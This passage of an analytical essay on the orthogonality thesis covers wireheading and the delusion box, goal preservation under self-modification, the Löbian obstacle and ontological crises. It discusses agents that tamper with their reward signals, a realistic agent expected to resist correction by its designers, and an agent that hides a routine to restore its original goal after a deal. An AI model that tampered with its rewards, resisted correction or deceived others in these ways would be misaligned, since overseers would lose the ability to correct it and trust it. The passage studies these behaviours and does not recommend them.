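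Skyrms also shows that Good's theorem holds when an agent gets no outside evidence and simply thinks harder about a subject. The agent can expect to choose at least as well afterwards, provided it trusts the beliefs it will end up with. Trust here means, for example, that if the agent learned now that it would later think rain 80% likely, it would think so at once. So whatever its utility function, an agent loses nothing in expectation by accepting a free upgrade to its thinking that it trusts in this way. But it still has to judge correctly which upgrades deserve that trust, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

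### How much depends on the goal

Good's theorem holds for every utility function, but how much an agent gains from information depends on its utility function. An agent that wanted only one paperclip could be sure of getting it by building A, so an answer about B would be worth nothing to it. The answer would also be worth nothing to an agent that needed at least 200 paperclips, because building B would be its only chance of getting them.

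An agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible, however, would value the answer exactly as much as the maximiser does. Without the answer, it would build B and expect 90 paperclips. With the answer, it would build A only if B would work, and expect 30, an improvement of 60. When there are two options, agents with exactly opposite preferences always gain the same amount from the same information, because without it they choose wrongly in the same cases (here, when B would work). Whether an agent has reason to learn therefore depends on its goal, but a very wide range of goals provide that reason, including directly opposed ones.

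Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to seek truth. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specifications. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if the agent lost nothing by using the resources and had nothing better to do, it would never stop. Likewise, the agent that wants one paperclip can ignore design B only because design A is certain to work.

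Agents can also be unsure what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for such agents. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide it to suit both. Under fairly general conditions, an agent will expect to gain by reflecting before it acts if it thinks reflection might reveal such differences between its options. A paperclip maximiser whose goal left nothing to clarify would not expect to gain from this kind of reflection.

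### When an agent is better off not knowing

Bostrom thinks an agent has the strongest incentive to improve its own reasoning when it has an unlimited goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the future as it liked. But he also describes several situations in which an agent would prefer less knowledge or intelligence, or at least have no use for more.

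The most obvious reason for an agent not to seek more knowledge or intelligence is that they can take more resources than they are worth. Learning takes time and effort, and what an agent knows takes up storage. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, since it now has less need for complex information processing. An AI could similarly give up computing power once it had finished the difficult part of its task.

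An agent with a reliable adviser may also need little intelligence of its own, though it must be able to tell that the adviser is reliable. Some inconsistencies in an agent's beliefs may not be worth correcting. Suppose an agent thinks rain is 60% likely and dry weather is also 60% likely. A bookmaker could sell it two tickets for 0.6 paperclips each, one that pays a paperclip if it rains and one that pays a paperclip if it stays dry. Only one ticket would pay, so the agent would be sure to lose 0.2 paperclips. If the agent never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, the inconsistency may do little harm, and removing it would be wasted effort.

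Some goals require the agent not to know something. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader would enjoy the novel more, but only without knowing who the villain is. A free plot summary would spoil the novel and leave the reader with the biography.

Other agents can also make knowledge a disadvantage. For example, robbers have little reason to threaten a bank clerk who is known not to have the combination to the safe. In an example from Schwarz, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes, and you may take one. If she expected you to look out of the window to see whether it was raining, she put $1 in the black box and left the white one empty. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and left the black one empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't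 look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your estimate before looking. On causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, you should refuse to look even though looking is free.

These exceptions show that more knowledge doesn't serve every goal in every situation. But most of them concern particular facts or a particular stage of a task, and an agent needs fairly accurate beliefs to use them. It must know which facts it can ignore, whether its adviser is honest and whether any bookmakers are around. A paperclip maximiser that stayed ignorant for such reasons could start learning again if its circumstances changed, unless it had already given up the ability, as the sea squirt does.

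A mind that wants to be stupid may value intelligence for a while, because it has to find a way to become stupid and perhaps to prevent anyone from reversing the change. Once it succeeds, it has no reason to improve itself. Goals about what an agent perceives are more troublesome, because designers might give an AI such a goal without realising it.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what very intelligent agents would do if they could control their own inputs. Its agents are versions of AIXI, an idealised learner with unlimited computing power. Each agent observes everything through a "delusion box", which initially leaves observations unchanged but can be programmed by the agent to show whatever it likes. The box stands for any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as tampering with a camera. Researchers often call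 this behaviour wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies the same problem in present AI systems.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ mainly in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that is part of its input | Sets the signal to its maximum |
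| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as early as possible, a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How far it narrows down which environment it is in | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The reward-seeker's case is the easiest to calculate, and Hibbard (2012) restates it in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 whenever the box exists, so it expects at least *P*. If it doesn't, it expects *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if there is no box, which makes at most *rP* + (1 − *P*) in all. It will therefore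 use the box once

*P* > *rP* + 1 − *P*

Moving the terms in *P* to the left gives *P*(2 − *r*) > 1, or

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

If the reward for honest work, *r*, is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If *r* is 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. No reward below the maximum will keep it out permanently, because it can explore until it is sure enough. It might also start sooner than the formula implies, since the formula assumes that the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. If it expected only *r* there too, it would switch as soon as *P* exceeded *r*, which is one half in the first example.

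The goal-seeker will use the box on even weaker evidence that it exists, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose it could reach the goal honestly in ten steps or use the box to fake the necessary observations in three. The faked success is worth 128 times as much, so the agent will use the box if it thinks there is more than one chance in 128 that the box exists.

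Hibbard remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments about these three agents, though written formally, are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau present most of their results as statements with supporting arguments. Still, the reward-seeker's inequality is hard to dispute if the agent wants only the signal. Ring and Orseau note that an agent would use the box even if it were a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful by its own utility function. The box does give the agent more of what it wants, so using it isn't a mistake.

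An agent that deludes itself can still be well informed. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace what they observe, and so lose information about their environment. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can change. Under certain simplifying assumptions, the best strategy for a reward-seeker is then the same as for an agent that wants only to survive, because it must stay intact to keep setting its reward to 1. Such an agent has reason to understand anything that might threaten it, and might well want more intelligence to defend itself.

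A survival agent's interest in the world would be limited, however. Ring and Orseau show that it will stop exploring in some environments. If it comes to believe that an action is likely enough to make the environment briefly delete its code, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the action has become safe.

### Why knowledge is hard to fake

The knowledge-seeker has little use for the box because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself. It already knows what they contain, as Orseau explains in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013). While it uses the box, it also can't learn more about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, though it may do so occasionally. Their argument is about an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works,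 but they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

But this knowledge-seeker can get stuck watching noise, because it values observations it finds improbable, and in a world with real randomness, noise is always improbable. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that it might watch a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the problem with simulated agents on a grid, where a square next to their starting point produces random inputs. Two agents of this type stopped exploring and watched the noise, while a third, which valued only observations that changed its beliefs about which world it was in, explored normally.

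Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a knowledge-seeking agent that doesn't treat noise as information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this type information-seeking and the type that does treat noise as information entropy-seeking. If both agents already know that a coin is fair, the entropy-seeking agent will keep watching it being tossed because each toss is unpredictable. The information-seeking agent gains nothing from watching, because the tosses reveal nothing more about the coin. A designer who wants an AI to value knowledge for its own sake therefore has to define knowledge in a way that excludes noise, just as a designer who wants it to value accuracy has to choose the right score.

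Orseau suggested that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by manipulating its environment to fake success. Ring and Orseau thought a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. If Orseau's suggestion were right, critics of the orthogonality thesis would have a strong argument, because agents with other goals would tend to deceive themselves as they became more capable, and only agents that valued knowledge for its own sake could be relied on to keep their beliefs accurate.

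### Goals about the world

Hibbard replied to this line of thought in his paper. He wanted a way to avoid self-deception that would work for many kinds of AI, and he found it by considering his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, probably resting and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves, and he judged how they were by his mental model of the house, not by what he could see. Someone with this concern has no reason to look at a picture of happy dogs instead.

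An agent with what Hibbard calls a model-based utility function works in the same way. It uses its history of actions and observations to build a model of the world, and then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. In one of his examples, the agent has to guess the next value of a variable that can be true or false. The variable is like a switch that someone resets at random every fourth step and leaves alone in between. An agent that watches it will guess correctly three times out of four, and will be right half the time on the fourth:

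(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent uses a delusion box to control what it observes, it can no longer track the switch, and its guesses will be right only half the time. Its expected utility would fall from 0.875 to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. If its utility had depended on its guesses matching its observations instead of the switch, it could have used the box to make every observation match its guess and scored 1.

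This agent keeps watching because it needs to see the switch to match it, even though it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Valuing knowledge as a final goal is therefore one way to avoid the delusion box, but not the only way.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, find Hibbard's case convincing. They compare two chess agents, one that wants its sensors to report the maximum reward and one that wants to reach a winning position on the board. The first will alter its sensors if it is sufficiently intelligent, but the second has no incentive to. They relate this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people the most pleasant delusions but make them useless to the real world. Only the agent that wants reward would enter the machine.

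Whether an agent keeps tracking reality depends partly on what its goal refers to. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to keep its paperclip counter accurate, while one that wants the counter to show a high number has a reason to tamper with it. The two may behave identically until tampering becomes possible. The same contrast exists between wanting people to be happy and wanting to see smiling faces. It applies whether the goal concerns paperclips, happiness or chess, so the content of an agent's goals can still vary widely. Weak orthogonality still holds, since even some of the agents that use the box can be highly intelligent.

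Hibbard acknowledges that his solution has limits. He demonstrated it with two examples and did not prove it for a broad class of agents. Designers have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in the model. If the world is completely predictable, the agent will have no reason to keep observing it once its model is accurate. Everitt and Hutter add that someone has to specify the utility function by hand. This may be difficult for a vague goal such as making people happy, and very difficult if the agent's model is a neural network that its designers can't interpret.

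A model-based goal can give an agent a reason not to improve its model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that such a goal works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores 90% confidence that a factory is working as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1). A new model might predict better but store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), which the old reward function would treat as 90% confidence that the factory had failed. An agent that foresaw this would have an instrumental reason to keep its old model, unless it could update the reward function to match the new model. Designers could remove this reason by making the agent plan as if its current model would never change, but the agent would then do nothing to stop an upgrade from reversing what it pursues.

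## Whether final goals survive self-modification

An agent that foresaw that an upgrade would reverse its goal would normally refuse it, just as Gandhi would refuse the pill. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect advanced agents to protect their final goals in this way. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. If it expected to spend 400 of its next 1,000 hours on checkers, it would lose 400 hours of chess, the only thing it wants, and it would value the checkers only after the change.

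Bostrom thinks goal preservation is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another computer has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as something with its goal does. The argument covers only final goals, and an intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of better ways to achieve its final goals.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees what a change would do and judges the result by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when an agent fails to do one or the other.

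### Three ways to value the future

In their model, the agent does something in the world at each step and also chooses the policy, or rule for selecting actions, that it will use at the next step. Alternatively, it chooses its next utility function, which then determines its policy. It can make any such change at any time. It values a course of action by adding up the utility it expects at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less:

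Value = E[*u*₀ + γ*u*₁ + γ²*u*₂ + …]

Agents can differ in which utility function they use to score the later steps, and in who they think will be choosing the actions:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy would go on choosing them, whatever it does to itself.
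- A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts what its modified self would actually do.

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. The interface has a bug, and by typing a certain command the agent can set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win 5% if it stopped caring about them. A win is worth 1 and any other result 0, so the value per game is:

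| Agent | If it keeps its goal | If it types the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent gets the highest possible value by no longer caring about chess. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might type the command by chance. It would be equally indifferent to damaging its own circuits.

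A theorem shows that if the realistic agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, then every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, while the newer result covers all optimal policies, however the agent breaks ties. The theorem still allows useful changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way, so designers need not penalize self-modification.

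Everitt and colleagues concede that it is "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well by the standard of its original utility function, since that is what it maximises. But the result is useful because the other two kinds of agent, hedonistic and ignorant, are easy to build by accident. Ordinary reinforcement learning resembles the hedonistic kind, and a designer who never considers that an agent might alter itself will probably build an ignorant one.

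The theorem holds for almost any utility function, so a realistic agent would preserve a goal of making paperclips as reliably as a goal of curing disease. The orthogonality thesis can hold for agents that change only if this is true. Preserving goals doesn't protect against the delusion box, however. An agent that wants a high reward signal will go on wanting one, and may still tamper with the program that sends it.

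One could also deny that the hedonistic agent ever had chess as its final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström take this view of similar cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that if an agent manipulates its own measure of success, its goal was always a high reading on that measure, and people were mistaken about it. That seems right, but designers might then not discover which goal they had built until the agent was clever enough to act on it.

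### Small mistakes over many steps

The theorem applies to an agent that always chooses the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but allows the agent four kinds of imperfection: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, too steep a discount on the future, and sometimes choosing options that are slightly worse than the best. Only the last of these can make the agent worse and worse as it modifies itself.

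The reason lies in the discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can get at most 1 unit of utility per step, so that the whole future is worth at most 10 from any point onwards. Suppose also that its first policy falls short of the best by no more than ε = 0.1, or 1% of that maximum. A loss that begins *n* steps later counts for only γⁿ times its size at the start. The agent's first choice can therefore lead to a successor that loses as much as

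ε / γⁿ

After 22 steps, the possible shortfall is about 1 unit, a tenth of everything the agent could still achieve. After 44 steps, it exceeds the full amount, 10 units, so the successor might achieve nothing. An agent that could not modify itself and stayed within 0.1 units of the best in every situation would never fall more than 0.1 units behind.

Limited knowledge does not have this effect. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it can lose at most

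2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2

units out of 10, however long it runs. It always does what is best according to its nearly correct utility function, and it will not adopt a policy that does worse by that standard.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that actual agents need not do so badly. Their model sets only the largest possible error, so agents whose mistakes are mostly small or cancel out could do much better. It also leaves out human operators who might correct the agent. And if the agent really cares less about later steps, it has lost very little by its own standard. The deterioration matters most to designers who care about the distant future and added the discount only to keep the agent's calculations manageable.

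The reassuring result about knowledge covers only false beliefs about the environment. The agent in the model still knows exactly which policy each modification will give it. A real agent that rewrites its own program may be much less sure of this than of anything in its environment.

The calculation also shows that self-improvement depends on one aspect of an agent's values, its patience. With γ at 0.99 and the same initial error, the worst case takes almost 690 steps to destroy everything, instead of 44. An agent that wants paperclips soon is therefore more exposed to this kind of deterioration than one that is nearly as happy to have them later. Patience would have the same effect for an agent that wanted to help people.

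### Trusting a cleverer successor

A careful agent might try to avoid mistakes by proving that each change is safe. *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like a pattern of tiles that repeats across a floor. Each agent has to be able to trust the next. If it wants a proof, it runs into a problem:

1. Agent A acts only when it can prove, in some logical system T, that the action is safe for its goal.
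2. A considers building B, a cleverer agent that follows the same rule and uses the same system.
3. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because B will think of actions that A cannot foresee. It has to approve them in general.
4. A can prove that B will act only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action will in fact be safe, A also has to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
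5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove a sentence of that form only if it can already prove that the action is safe. A is therefore back to checking B's actions one by one.

If T is consistent, it cannot prove that every statement it proves is true. Suppose T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T also proves that 0 is not 1, so T could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. This would prove T's own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

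An agent A that reasons in a formal system T could build a successor that reasons in a weaker system, which T can prove reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so the agents would lose reasoning power with every generation. This difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, limits self-improvement by proof in the same way whatever the agents' goals are.

One way to avoid this problem is to keep part of the agent fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. The commenter expects this to make it easier to show that the AI will have certain desirable properties. The drawback is that the agent could never improve the fixed part, however flawed it turned out to be.

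An agent could also settle for high confidence instead of proof, as people do when they install software, but small risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 changes has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, and the risks are independent, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent would have to keep the risk from each change down to about one in 100,000.

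Existing systems that edit their own code rely on tests, but a good test result can be a poor guide to how well later versions will perform. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that produce modified versions of themselves. Earlier methods built on the versions that scored best on programming tests, assuming these would also lead to the best further versions. They found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for self-improvement. This finding concerns ability, not goals, but a successor's goals are probably harder to test than its programming ability.

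### Reasons to change a final goal

An agent that foresees everything correctly will sometimes still choose to change its final goal. The theorem about realistic agents rules this out by assuming that a modification affects the environment only through the agent's later actions, that the utility function does not depend on modifications, and that storing a complicated utility function uses no resources. Bostrom lists four situations in which a rational agent might change its goal, and in each, one of these assumptions is false.

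Two of them involve other agents. In social signalling, others can see an agent's goals and treat it accordingly. An agent that might break its promises will miss out on good deals, so it may adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. Others may also have preferences about the agent's goals, and it may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start valuing a marketer's products, and that a system defeated in war might accept a modification that keeps part of its original goal to avoid destruction.

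An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. For example, it might want to be motivated by compassion. Finally, a goal takes up storage and processing. Suppose a clause in an agent's utility function has a one-in-a-million chance of ever affecting a decision, and would then be worth 1,000 paperclips. The clause's expected value is a thousandth of a paperclip, and the agent should delete it if it could gain more by using the memory for something else.

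Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that an AI can sometimes serve its current goal by changing that goal as a signal to others. In one of their examples, an AI wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward. Suppose her cooperation would bring it 100 paperclips and the reward would use up 10. Once Alice has been nice, the AI does better by withholding the reward. She foresees this, so she isn't nice and the AI gets nothing. If it visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking the promise would be worse than keeping it, Alice cooperates and the AI ends up with 90 paperclips.

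On one account, an agent will usually have reason to change its own utility function only if three conditions hold: it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change. An AI among a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes, and one in an extremely competitive environment might have to give up nearly all of its original goal to survive.

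An agent's intelligence affects whether it notices such opportunities, so Miller and his co-authors count these cases against the orthogonality thesis. But they distinguish strong orthogonality, which says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from weak orthogonality, which says that each such combination is possible in some environment. (This isn't Yudkowsky's distinction.) Their examples refute only the strong version, which Bostrom's wording doesn't require.

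The examples count more against the claim that an agent's goal will stay the same as it improves. A series of changes, each sensible by the goal the agent has at the time, can leave it working against the goal it started with. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies, and each adopts a goal that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 of each object, while agreement would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War scores 100 by their shared goal and agreement scores 150, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

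An agent that changes its goal to secure a deal could write a restriction into that first change, so that it would accept later changes only if they were also good by its original goal. But it might also hide a routine that restored its original goal after the deal was done. Its partners would therefore want convincing evidence that the change was real and lasting, and an agent that couldn't provide it would gain little by changing.

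### Agents that reconsider what they want

None of these agents comes to think its old goal was mistaken. An agent with vague values may revise them for a different reason, and the theorem by London and Mohseni shows when it can expect to benefit. Suppose the agent values an option at 5, and reflection might reveal two equally likely versions of it, one worth 8 and one worth 2. If the agent can choose between them, it will get 8 instead of the average of 5. When reflection uses resources, the agent should continue as long as it expects the next round to gain more than those resources are worth.

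The theorem requires that the value an agent assigns to an option now equal the average value it expects to assign after reflecting. A paperclip maximiser about to become a staple maximiser would violate this condition, because it would expect to value a paperclip factory less after the change. The theorem therefore supports working out one's existing values in more detail, but gives no reason to replace them.

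In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. The standard case for goal preservation, which he calls "the finality argument", makes this assumption. He argues that an agent will reinterpret its goal as its concepts change. He also makes an argument he regards as incontrovertible. A general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if some higher value supports it, so it would adopt only goals it considered valid by the values it recognised. Defenders of the finality argument say that people change their goals because evolution left their minds muddled. Totschnig accepts that this is sometimes true, but thinks people also change their goals because they have reached a new view of where value comes from.

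Totschnig infers too quickly that a machine able to understand justification would need it for its own goals. Häggström's answer about the maximiser that turns to ecosystems applies here too. A machine that gave up paperclips because nothing justified them would have wanted all along to pursue only justified goals. Totschnig could reply that this answer is circular, as Häggström partly admitted, and that opponents of Totschnig's view picture a general intelligence as a larger version of today's narrow programs. He may be right about some designs, but to refute the orthogonality thesis he would have to show that no general intelligence could have a fixed standard of choice, and his account of goals does not show that.

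If he is right, people need not fear that a powerful AI would turn everything into paperclips, but designers also could not rely on one to keep serving people.

### Goals that refer to the agent

Armstrong excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence from the thesis. Some critics argue that this seemingly small exception is broad enough to defeat the thesis. They reason that an agent trying to improve the whole physical world is part of that world, so its world model must include itself, and any goal about the world is partly about its own machinery. They picture such an agent as a planner and a world model that could undermine each other. The planner could corrupt the world model so that everything looked perfect, and the world model could give the planner false predictions that led it to make events match the model's errors. The critics conclude that every capable agent needs an extra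 value, keeping its world model intact, to prevent this.

One good reply is that an agent that wants real paperclips already has an instrumental reason to keep its model accurate, like Hibbard's agent that has to track a switch, so it needs no extra value. Another is that the picture of a scheming world model assumes that the model chooses its predictions for their effects on the world. A model that only fits its predictions to the evidence doesn't do this, so designers can avoid the conflict by not building a second agent inside the first.

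A goal can also apply to an agent's own machinery without singling it out. A paperclip maximiser might one day turn its hardware into paperclips, but it can still improve the hardware until then. A goal limits self-improvement when it requires the machinery to be in a particular state. An agent that wanted above all to keep its present planning algorithm could be highly intelligent if someone built it that way, but it would never replace the algorithm with a better one. Such goals are an exception to the independence of goals and self-improvement. They include more than a wish to be stupid, but not every goal about the physical world.

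### What a stable goal costs

The design most likely to keep an arbitrary goal is a realistic agent whose goal doesn't refer to its own workings, and which chooses very accurately and knows what each modification will do. If its designers give it the wrong utility function, Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist correction. If they try to teach it their values gradually by letting its utility function change as it learns, it will have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. They could avoid this by giving it a fixed final goal of doing whatever their values turn out to require, so that learning changes only its estimate of what that is.

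Protecting its goals also has drawbacks for the agent. A realistic agent may remove any habit of exploring that lowers its expected utility, and then never discover that its picture of the world is wrong. It may have to turn down deals that require a visible change of goal. If it insists on proof, it must leave its basic reasoning unchanged or do without successors it can't vouch for, and if it relies on tests, it has to test very thoroughly. A paperclip maximiser with no deadline and no rivals could spend a century checking each upgrade, but one that wanted as many paperclips as possible by Friday would have to improve itself less or accept a greater risk that its goal would change.

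## Goals whose concepts change as knowledge improves

The proof that a realistic agent keeps its goal assumes that the agent can always apply its old utility function to the future it predicts. Learning can undermine this assumption, because a goal has to be stated in terms of an ontology, the set of things and properties the agent uses to describe the world. The agent may discover that those things don't exist or aren't what it took them to be. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum theory that may not include atoms at all, it can no longer use its goal to judge which states of the world are better.

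Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might then manipulate its inputs, as the reward-seeker does with the delusion box. Ontological crises therefore threaten goals about the world, the kind Hibbard recommended to protect against self-deception.

### Two ways to count paperclips

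Suppose a paperclip maximiser starts with an ontology in which paperclips are a basic kind of object, like the pieces in a chess program. It can recognise and count them, but it has never had to consider what makes something a paperclip. Then it learns physics and comes to describe the world as quantum fields. It could now translate its goal by shape, counting every region where the fields form steel wire bent into the usual loops. Or it could translate by function, counting every region where they form something that holds sheets of paper together and releases them undamaged. The two translations give the same total for the contents of an office drawer, but they disagree about less familiar things:

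| What the agent makes | Count by shape | Count by function |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paperclips from a kilogram of steel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clips one-hundredth as long, from the same steel | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 patches of static charge that hold paper together | 0 | 5,000 |

In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) asked whether a maximiser might interpret the word "paperclip" more loosely once it learned that static electricity can attract paper. Differences in definition matter because a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest by its own definition, so two agents could agree about every paperclip that had ever existed and still fill the world with different things.

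*Ontology identification* describes the same problem for an AI that wants diamonds and defines them as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the AI learns nuclear physics, it can redefine carbon as atoms with six protons. Carbon-14 fits that definition and forms the same bonds, but it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, so the AI has to decide whether it counts. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and argues that choosing how to translate an old concept into new terms can settle a question of value.

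An agent that didn't translate its goal into its new concepts would behave strangely. Suppose the maximiser is 99.99% sure that the world consists of quantum fields, but cares only about paperclips that are basic objects. Nothing it could do in a quantum world has any value to it, so all its choices depend on the 0.01% chance that the old theory is true. It would give up a billion ordinary paperclips for a 0.01% chance of making one basic paperclip, because that chance has an expected value of 0.0001 and the billion are worth nothing. It could predict the world accurately and still achieve nothing that its designers wanted.

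Geraschenko also asked about an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think this agent differed from the paperclip maximiser. If either agent were certain that what it wanted did not exist and could not be translated into something that did, it would score all outcomes the same and have no reason to improve itself.

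### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed a mechanical way to translate a goal. The agent has an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states. For each state, the model gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe and of where each action will lead. The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state *s*, the probability that it corresponds to each old state *t*. The new utility of *s* is then an average of the old utilities:

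*U*(new)(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(old)(*t*)

To choose φ, the method also uses a second map, from old states to new ones, and tests how well each model reproduces the other's predictions. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. This should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The method repeats the test for every action and in both directions, makes a similar comparison for observations, and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy. It relies only on the models' structure, so the names of the states make no difference.

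De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares in between look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search found the map below. The last column applies the same map to an agent that had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares.

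| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The second now considers the middle square half as good as its target, although no square was half as good in its old model. It would choose the middle square over a gamble with a 40% chance of square 4 and a 60% chance of square 1. If the map had matched the middle square to old square 2, the agent would have taken the gamble. Because the corridor is symmetrical, its structure gives no reason to match the middle square to old square 2 rather than old square 3.

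De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It also requires choosing a measure of the discrepancy between models, and different measures could favour different maps. Taylor thinks choosing a measure is more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality.

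A theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) identifies which concepts are guaranteed to survive a change of theory. It applies to two models that make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variables must account for everything that connects the two sets. A variable in the first model is then guaranteed to have a counterpart in the second only if it can also be worked out from either set alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Every portion of the gas has the same temperature, so it can be worked out from either of two separate portions, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. An agent that wanted to keep a gas at 20 degrees could therefore adopt a new theory of gases and still find temperature in it,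 as long as both theories made the same predictions about those portions.

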